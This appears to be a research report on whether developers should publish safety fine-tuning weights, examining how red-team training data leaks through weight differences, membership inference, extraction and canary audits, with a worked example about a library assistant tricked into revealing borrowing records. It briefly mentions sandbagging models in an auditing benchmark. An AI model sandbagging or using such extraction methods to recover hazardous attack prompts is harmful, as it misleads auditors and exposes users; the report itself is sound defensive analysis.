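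Reinforcement learning may tolerate noise better, at least when the target behaviour is simple. Wu and colleagues used LoRA and differentially private training to make GPT-2 Large continue film reviews in a positive tone. The average reward was 3.32 without privacy, 3.20 at ε = 4 and only 0.71 at ε = 1. Every example in this task teaches the same behaviour, which suits differential privacy. Performance would probably fall further with a red-team set that covers dozens of unrelated weaknesses.

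Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, report that a private version of the AdamW optimiser improved alignment by up to 15% over earlier private methods at ε between 2 and 5. The algorithm printed in the paper clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of clipping each example's gradient separately. One example could then change the entire clipped gradient, so the same privacy guarantee would need far more noise than DP-SGD uses. This makes the reported gain hard to interpret.

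A developer can also apply the privacy step before training. The method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* turns each private preference pair into a vector representing the difference between its two answers. It groups similar vectors and fits a small reward model to each group, all under differential privacy. A language model then writes several answers to each of a set of public prompts, and one of the reward models picks the best and worst to form a new pair. The final training set contains none of the private text, and the developer can train any number of models on it without weakening the privacy guarantee.

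At ε = 2, a Pythia model trained on the new pairs had a win rate of 56.48% on the Anthropic data, compared with 37.02% for one trained on real pairs. Some of this gain may come from the quality of the newly written answers. Using public prompts is a serious limitation for red-team data. The method could transfer a general preference for refusing, but the new data would not include an attack that no public prompt resembles.

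### Cheaper measures

Most developers will probably start with measures that need no new training algorithm. Each affects only some grades of disclosure.

| Measure | What it should make harder to recover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Text | Direct, from planted medical records |
| Fewer passes over the data | Text and membership | Direct |
| Lower LoRA rank | Text | Direct |
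| Dropout, or leaving out modules | Membership | Direct |
| Rewriting transcripts | The testers' own words | Indirect only |
| Mixing in unrelated data | Subject | Direct for subject, inconsistent for membership |

Removing duplicates has the clearest support. Bossy and colleagues' adapters recalled repeated medical records far more often than unrepeated ones, and the pattern held at both three and ten repetitions. Exact matching won't find 50 reworded versions of an attack, so a developer would have to compare prompts by meaning. Keeping only a few versions would also shrink the families of similar prompts that weaken a differential privacy guarantee, though it might leave the model less resistant to new wordings. Repeated stock refusals can stay because they reveal little.

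Stopping training earlier may limit memorisation without reducing accuracy. When Bossy and colleagues tracked a Llama model through training, memorisation kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Ran and colleagues saw the same pattern for membership inference in their longer runs. Using a lower adapter rank also reduced accuracy only slightly in the medical tests. But neither measure hides the subject of the training data, which can be identified even from rank-1 adapters.

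Bossy and colleagues also tested one change to the training objective and one to the inputs. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model is never trained to reproduce a whole passage, and it reduced memorisation further when combined with LoRA. NEFTune, which adds noise to the input vectors, did not.

A developer could have a language model paraphrase each transcript before training. An outsider who extracted the text would then get only the paraphrase, which would protect the tester's style and personal details as long as the paraphrasing removed them. The paraphrase would have to preserve the attack, or the example would no longer teach the model to resist it. An outsider could therefore identify the subject as easily as before, and the wording might still be hazardous. None of the studies above tests this directly. The nearest evidence is the work on synthetic preference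 pairs, which replaces private prompts instead of rewording them.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data can help hide a narrow subject, but the effect of added data on membership inference is less predictable. When Yang and colleagues mixed in synthetic privacy data, the smallest amount lowered the AUC on the harmlessness pairs to 0.681, but larger amounts raised it back to about its original value. Training always lasted 100 steps, so the added data also changed how often the model saw the original pairs.

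None of these measures does much against functional recovery, because a rival can still train on the model's own refusals.

### Auditing with planted examples

A developer can test a finished model for leakage by adding invented examples, called canaries, to the training data and looking for them after training. Suppose the developer of the library assistant writes 200 questions about novels that don't exist, trains on a random 100 and keeps the other 100 as controls. If a membership test can't separate the two groups, or prompting recovers no more of the trained questions than of the controls, the audit has detected no leakage.

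One common score is exposure. The auditor ranks a planted string among all the candidates of the same kind by how likely the model finds it, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With 256 candidates, a string ranked first has an exposure of 8 bits, and one ranked 128th has 1 bit. Random ranking gives an average exposure of about 1.44 bits. Marek and colleagues measured almost exactly that at ε = 0.1, so their attack ranked the planted strings no better than chance.

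An audit can disprove a privacy claim more easily than it can confirm one. Suppose a test flags 30% of planted examples and 1% of controls. Ignoring δ and sampling error, differential privacy then requires e^ε to be at least 30, so ε is at least 3.4. A developer who had calculated ε = 1 would know that the training code or the privacy accounting contained an error.

An audit may find no leakage only because the attack was weak. Marek and colleagues trained a LoRA on chat dialogues without any privacy protection. An attack using a shadow model had an AUC of 0.86, but one using the base model had an AUC of 0.51. An auditor who ran only the second attack would have declared an unprotected adapter safe. Auditors can check an attack's strength by training another version in which the canaries appear many times and confirming that the audit finds them.

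The number of canaries matters too. If an auditor plants 100 and extracts none, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 prompts in a set of 10,000. The estimate also applies only to examples like the canaries. To measure the risk to masked red-team prompts, the developer should plant canaries in masked prompts, at a similar length and with as many variants as a real attack has. Canaries in the answers would overstate that risk, because the model is trained to produce the answers. If real attacks appear in many variants, using a single random string as the canary could understate it.

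The comparison model must be chosen just as carefully. Yang and colleagues report that their privacy data made canaries less likely, but the baseline model had never trained on those canaries, so it had not memorised them. The added pairs taught the model to withhold identifiers, which could by itself explain the drop. A fair baseline would have trained on the same strings without being taught to withhold them.

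Random canaries also can't test whether an update reveals the subject of its training data, because the canaries have no common subject. A model could pass every canary audit and still reveal, in the first few tokens of unrelated text, what its developer trained it to refuse.

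## Deciding what to release

A developer with a safety update can keep the model behind an API, which answers requests without giving out the weights, or it can publish merged weights, a separate adapter, a series of checkpoints, or the weights together with the training data. An audit alone can't determine which option to choose, because the same leak may be trivial or serious depending on the transcripts.

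### What each form of release adds

The table compares these options, assuming the base model is public. Entries marked M rest on measurement, and those marked I rest on inference. Nearly all the measurements come from stand-ins such as news articles, synthetic documents and public chat data, so an M doesn't mean that anyone has tried the method on private red-team data.

| Release | Subject | Style and make-up | Membership | Functional recovery | Text |
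|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Partly, from what the model refuses (M) | Style of the answers only (I) | Little without token probabilities (I) | Likely, by training on the answers (I) | Unlikely if users can't alter the chat template (I) |
| Merged weights | Often for a narrow update, patchily for full post-training (M) | Partly, for a narrow update (M) | Strong after full fine-tuning, weaker after LoRA (M) | Yes (M) | Near-copies of ordinary chat data (M), few masked prompts (I) |
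| Separate adapter | As for merged weights (M) | As for merged weights (I) | Moderate (M) | As for merged weights (I) | Little at low rank (M) |
| Checkpoint series | More, because each stage is separate (I) | More (I) | More (I) | At least as much (I) | Sometimes more than the last checkpoint gives (M) |
| Weights with data | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |

Exposure increases most when a developer goes from offering an API to publishing weights of any kind, because published weights give outsiders control of the chat template. However, an API can still leak training data through distillation. Barbero and colleagues point out that if a model repeats training examples in its answers, a competitor who trains on those answers is partly training on the original data.

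Choosing between merged weights and an adapter matters much less, because an outsider can subtract the public base model from the merged weights. A developer can choose whichever is more convenient. A checkpoint series deserves more thought, since it lets outsiders study the safety stage separately. Amazon offers a restricted version of such a series through Nova Forge, a service that gives customers access to pre-trained, mid-trained and post-trained checkpoints so they can customise its Nova models. How much these customers could learn about Nova's safety training depends on whether they can compare the weights directly.

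A developer also has to consider what it has already published, because anyone with the weights of two versions of a model can compute the difference between them. Mistral offered a preview of its Large 4 model through an API on 6 October 2026. It then trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning and released only the improved version's weights. Mistral reports that the average refusal rate for malicious computer-security requests rose from 95% in the preview to 97% in the released version. Outsiders can't isolate the weight change behind that improvement, because they never had the preview's weights.

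Mistral's next update could be more revealing. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company has observed that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run their own copies will get the improvement only by downloading a new version, and anyone who keeps both versions can then subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference will be harder to interpret if Mistral combines the new safeguards with a lot of other training.

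### How much harm a leak would add

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people can already do with existing tools. The same test suits leaked training data, because a lot of safety data is already public:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains about 169,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic published nearly 39,000 red-team transcripts alongside it.
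- WildJailbreak, from Ai2, contains about 262,000 prompts with answers. In roughly 83,000 of them, a jailbreak disguises a harmful request.
- The supervised data for Tülu 3, Ai2's open post-training recipe, contains about 939,000 examples, of which roughly 111,000 come from safety collections.

A list of refused subjects usually reveals little that isn't already available. Developers publish usage policies that name the main categories, and anyone can find others by asking the model. The exceptions are subjects that are themselves sensitive, such as a named patient or a weakness known only inside the company.

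The harm from leaking a working attack prompt is hard to judge from public collections. An attacker who already has the 83,000 jailbreaks in WildJailbreak gains almost nothing from another in the same style. But other developers can train on those jailbreaks too, so an unpublished technique may work on models that resist all of them. The developer can estimate the added harm by trying the prompt on its own earlier models and on other companies' models, and if the prompt fails on all of them, a leak would add little harm.

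The added harm from releasing a hazardous answer depends on whether it contains something that a reader couldn't easily find elsewhere, which only an expert in the subject can judge. The harmful replies in Anthropic's red-team transcripts came from models built by 2022, and WildJailbreak pairs its harmful requests with refusals, so neither collection shows what a much more capable model might reveal in 2026. The developer can often avoid the problem by not training on the hazardous answer. Supervised tuning needs only the prompt and a refusal. Preference training also needs a rejected answer, but a vague or incorrect one may be enough to teach the model to refuse.

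Marginal risk isn't a useful test for whether to release a tester's personal details, because publishing one person's address doesn't reduce the harm of publishing another's. These details also contribute nothing to the safety training, so the developer should remove them first.

A costly preference set is the easiest to compare with public alternatives. A rival can download HH-RLHF and the Tülu 3 data for free, so a leak of similar pairs would save it little money. But public data isn't always a good substitute. In Fang and colleagues' test, safety data generated by OLMo 2 itself protected the model far better than the public BeaverTails data, so the released weights were worth more to a rival than that dataset.

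### The case for publishing weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors can do more with a model's weights than with an API. With the weights, they can use gradients to search for attacks, examine the model's activations, and fine-tune it to see which abilities its training has suppressed but not removed.

The measured advantage of releasing weights depends on the task. Shenoy and colleagues used the introspection adapter, which requires the weights, to get at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. In the agent test, though, the adapter did only slightly better than a tool that has the model continue prepared openings, and a company could allow that through an API without publishing anything. The case for releasing weights is stronger when behaviour is deliberately concealed. Ten earlier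 detection methods could not reliably identify the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models, but the introspection adapter gave some sign of the sandbagging.

Safety research also depends on published weights, and often on published data, as the many studies of OLMo 2 show. Shenoy and colleagues released their adapters, models and datasets, so other teams can test their method and use it to read new adapters.

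Published weights also let people share fixes. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can install a safety adapter as soon as someone publishes it. If the developer withholds the adapter to protect its red-team data, the hospital's copy keeps the weakness that the adapter fixes. This matters more as more organisations run their own models. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses had open-weight models in production. Gupta also quotes Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services, who says that many customers want to control their models and train them on their own data.

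### The case for restriction

A developer can withdraw an API but can't recall downloaded weights. Outsiders can try new extraction methods on those files as they are invented, so an audit in 2026 can't show what someone will be able to recover in 2030. This also applies to a published adapter whose prompts seem safely masked today.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that for some highly capable models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits, and that developers can pursue many of the same benefits in other ways. Their main concern is misuse of the model, but the argument also applies to its training data. An auditor can examine the weights under contract without the developer publishing them. Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors access to weights, but they propose technical, physical and legal safeguards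 for audits, so their argument does not support public release.

Barbero and colleagues warn that if a company's competitive advantage comes from secret training data and its models repeat that data, releasing the models puts the advantage at risk. This is a good reason for the company to keep its weights private, but a weak reason for regulators or the public to want them kept private.

Some developers combine the two approaches by delaying release. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security leaders and government authorities before publishing Large 4's weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The delay gives the developer time to find and fix weaknesses before the first release, so there is no earlier public version to compare with the fixed one.

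Developers can reduce the risk from most safety data by cleaning it, and the benefits of release then seem to outweigh the remaining risk. Restricting release makes more sense when the data contains hazardous answers that are hard to find elsewhere, or when it points to a weakness that attackers can still exploit.

### What developers disclose in late 2026

Open-weight developers have recently been much more willing to publish their models than their training data. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) says it excluded the data for its own held-out test tasks from training. That helps readers judge the test scores, but not identify the refusals or preference pairs that shaped the model.

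Amazon has described the safety data for its Nova models in general terms. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* mentions demonstrations in several languages, human preference data and a reward model trained on internally annotated examples. Some of the preference data came from earlier evaluations, so an example first used as a test could later influence the weights. Amazon's transparency report also lists automated and manual red teaming and proprietary evaluation datasets. Outsiders can learn about Amazon's methods from these documents, but not what its testers found.

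Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of an index of company disclosure, scored Amazon zero on whether it named its five largest public datasets. Amazon had answered with broad categories, such as licensed, proprietary and open-source data.

Mistral disclosed even less about Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on its fine-tuning data, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a reference page for the tuned model, lists the collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Mistral did publish both the base and tuned weights, so anyone can compute the delta for its entire post-training. Outsiders therefore have more material for studying the private data than official information about it. Cornelißen reported on 30 October that a detailed technical report on Large 4 was still to come.

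Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave a fuller account in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. People wrote the first safety prompts, covering categories such as violence and fraud, and an automated attacker developed them into jailbreaks. Moonshot published the method and the weights but not the resulting prompts. Its newer Kimi K3 also has open weights, with licence conditions for large companies. Cornelißen compares these conditions with Mistral's licence, which requires any company that sells access to the hosted model to get separate permission. Such terms control who may profit from the weights but don't give access to the training data.

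### European rules on training data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Open-weight models are not exempt. The European Commission's template for the summary covers public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data used at every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

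The summary doesn't have to include any examples, so a company could comply fully without revealing any red-team prompts. A developer must name the large public datasets it used but can describe private ones in general terms, which protects trade secrets. Of the five grades, the summary discloses the broad subject of the data and something about its make-up, and leaves the rest private.

Most adapters probably won't need their own summary. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary safety fine-tuning uses far less.

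Early results suggest that the summaries vary in quality and can be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin evaluates them section by section. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) scored Amazon's summary 88 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness in its general assessment. A separate entry, AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2*, lists the same web address for the model but records that the lab couldn't find a summary.

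What the weights themselves contain matters more under privacy law. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. When weights are public, they have to consider more people and more methods than when a model stays inside one company.

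The opinion lists membership inference, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks a developer may need to test for. A developer that wants to call its adapter anonymous therefore needs records of such tests. A small audit may not be enough, because finding no leak among 100 planted examples doesn't rule out a leak rate that a regulator would consider significant. The developer has far less to prove if it removes testers' details and other personal data before training.

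### A worked decision

Suppose the developer of the library assistant has 5,000 transcripts from paid testers. In 4,850 of them, the testers try to make the assistant reveal the endings of novels. In the other 150, they pretend to be checking an overdue notice, and the assistant tells them what another reader has borrowed. Nobody outside the company knows about this weakness. The base model is public, and the developer wants to publish a rank-16 adapter that corrects both problems.

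Before training, the developer removes names, tester IDs and all real borrowing records. It then randomly sets aside 1,000 of the 4,850 ordinary transcripts as controls, keeping rewordings of the same attack together. Otherwise, the model could learn a control's attack from a reworded copy in the training data. The developer also adds 100 invented prompts to the training data, masked in the same way as the real ones, and keeps 100 similar prompts out.

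| Test | Result that favours release | Result that favours retraining | Result that favours restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 100,000 texts and look for near-copies | Training and control transcripts appear at the same rate | Training transcripts appear more often | Sensitive text still appears after retraining |
| Test membership at a 1% false-positive rate | The test finds about 1% of members | It finds many more | It still does, and confirming membership could harm someone |
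| Look for the planted prompts | Trained ones are no easier to recover than controls | Trained ones are easier to recover | They remain easier after retraining, and the real prompts are hazardous |
| Ask ten analysts to guess the subject from the weights | They name only spoilers | They name overdue notices | They still name them, and the attack still works |
| Try 300 new versions of the overdue-notice attack | None succeeds | A few succeed | Many succeed, and retraining doesn't help |

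In the first test, the developer should compare rates, not raw counts, because there are 3,850 ordinary training transcripts and only 1,000 controls. If the samples contain near-copies of 77 training transcripts and 20 controls, both rates are 2%, and the test shows no sign of memorisation. If they contain near-copies of 77 training transcripts but only 2 controls, the rates are 2% and 0.2%, and the developer should retrain with a lower rank or fewer passes.

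The membership test needs the controls to set its threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 10 of the 1,000 controls score above it. With so few, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a leak would be evident if 20% of members scored above the threshold, but not if only 1.5% did.

Suppose the adapter passes the first three tests, but eight of the ten analysts name overdue notices as the subject. The developer retrains it with several thousand ordinary library conversations, including real questions about overdue books that the assistant should answer. This partly hides the subject and discourages the assistant from refusing legitimate questions. Two of ten new analysts then name overdue notices. The developer gives another ten analysts an adapter trained without the 150 transcripts to see how many would guess the subject anyway, and one does. With so few analysts, the developer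 can't tell from the difference between two and one whether the retrained adapter still leaks the subject.

The last test now matters most. If none of the 300 new attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 1%. An outsider who worked out the subject would then gain little against the new model, so the developer can reasonably publish the adapter. If 30 succeed, the adapter could direct attackers to a weakness they can still exploit one time in ten. Until it has a better fix, the developer should then offer the assistant only through an API, where it can block suspicious requests.

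The decision would be harder if an earlier version with the weakness were already public. Publishing the fix could help attackers find the weakness in old copies, but withholding it would leave the people who run those copies unprotected. The developer could warn the largest known users in advance and combine the fix with other training. If attackers could probably find the weakness without the fix, the developer should publish it soon.

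Finally, the developer might want to publish the harmless spoiler transcripts with the adapter to help other researchers, but this could expose the other 150 transcripts. An outsider could train a new adapter on the published transcripts and compare it with the released one. Part of the difference would come from the overdue-notice data, though differences between training runs would make the comparison less precise. The developer can avoid this risk by training a second adapter from the public base on the spoiler transcripts alone and publishing the data with that adapter instead. Releasing the full adapter as well would make the comparison possible again, so the developer has to choose between publishing the data and publishing the complete fix, or accept that outsiders may learn what the missing transcripts were about.
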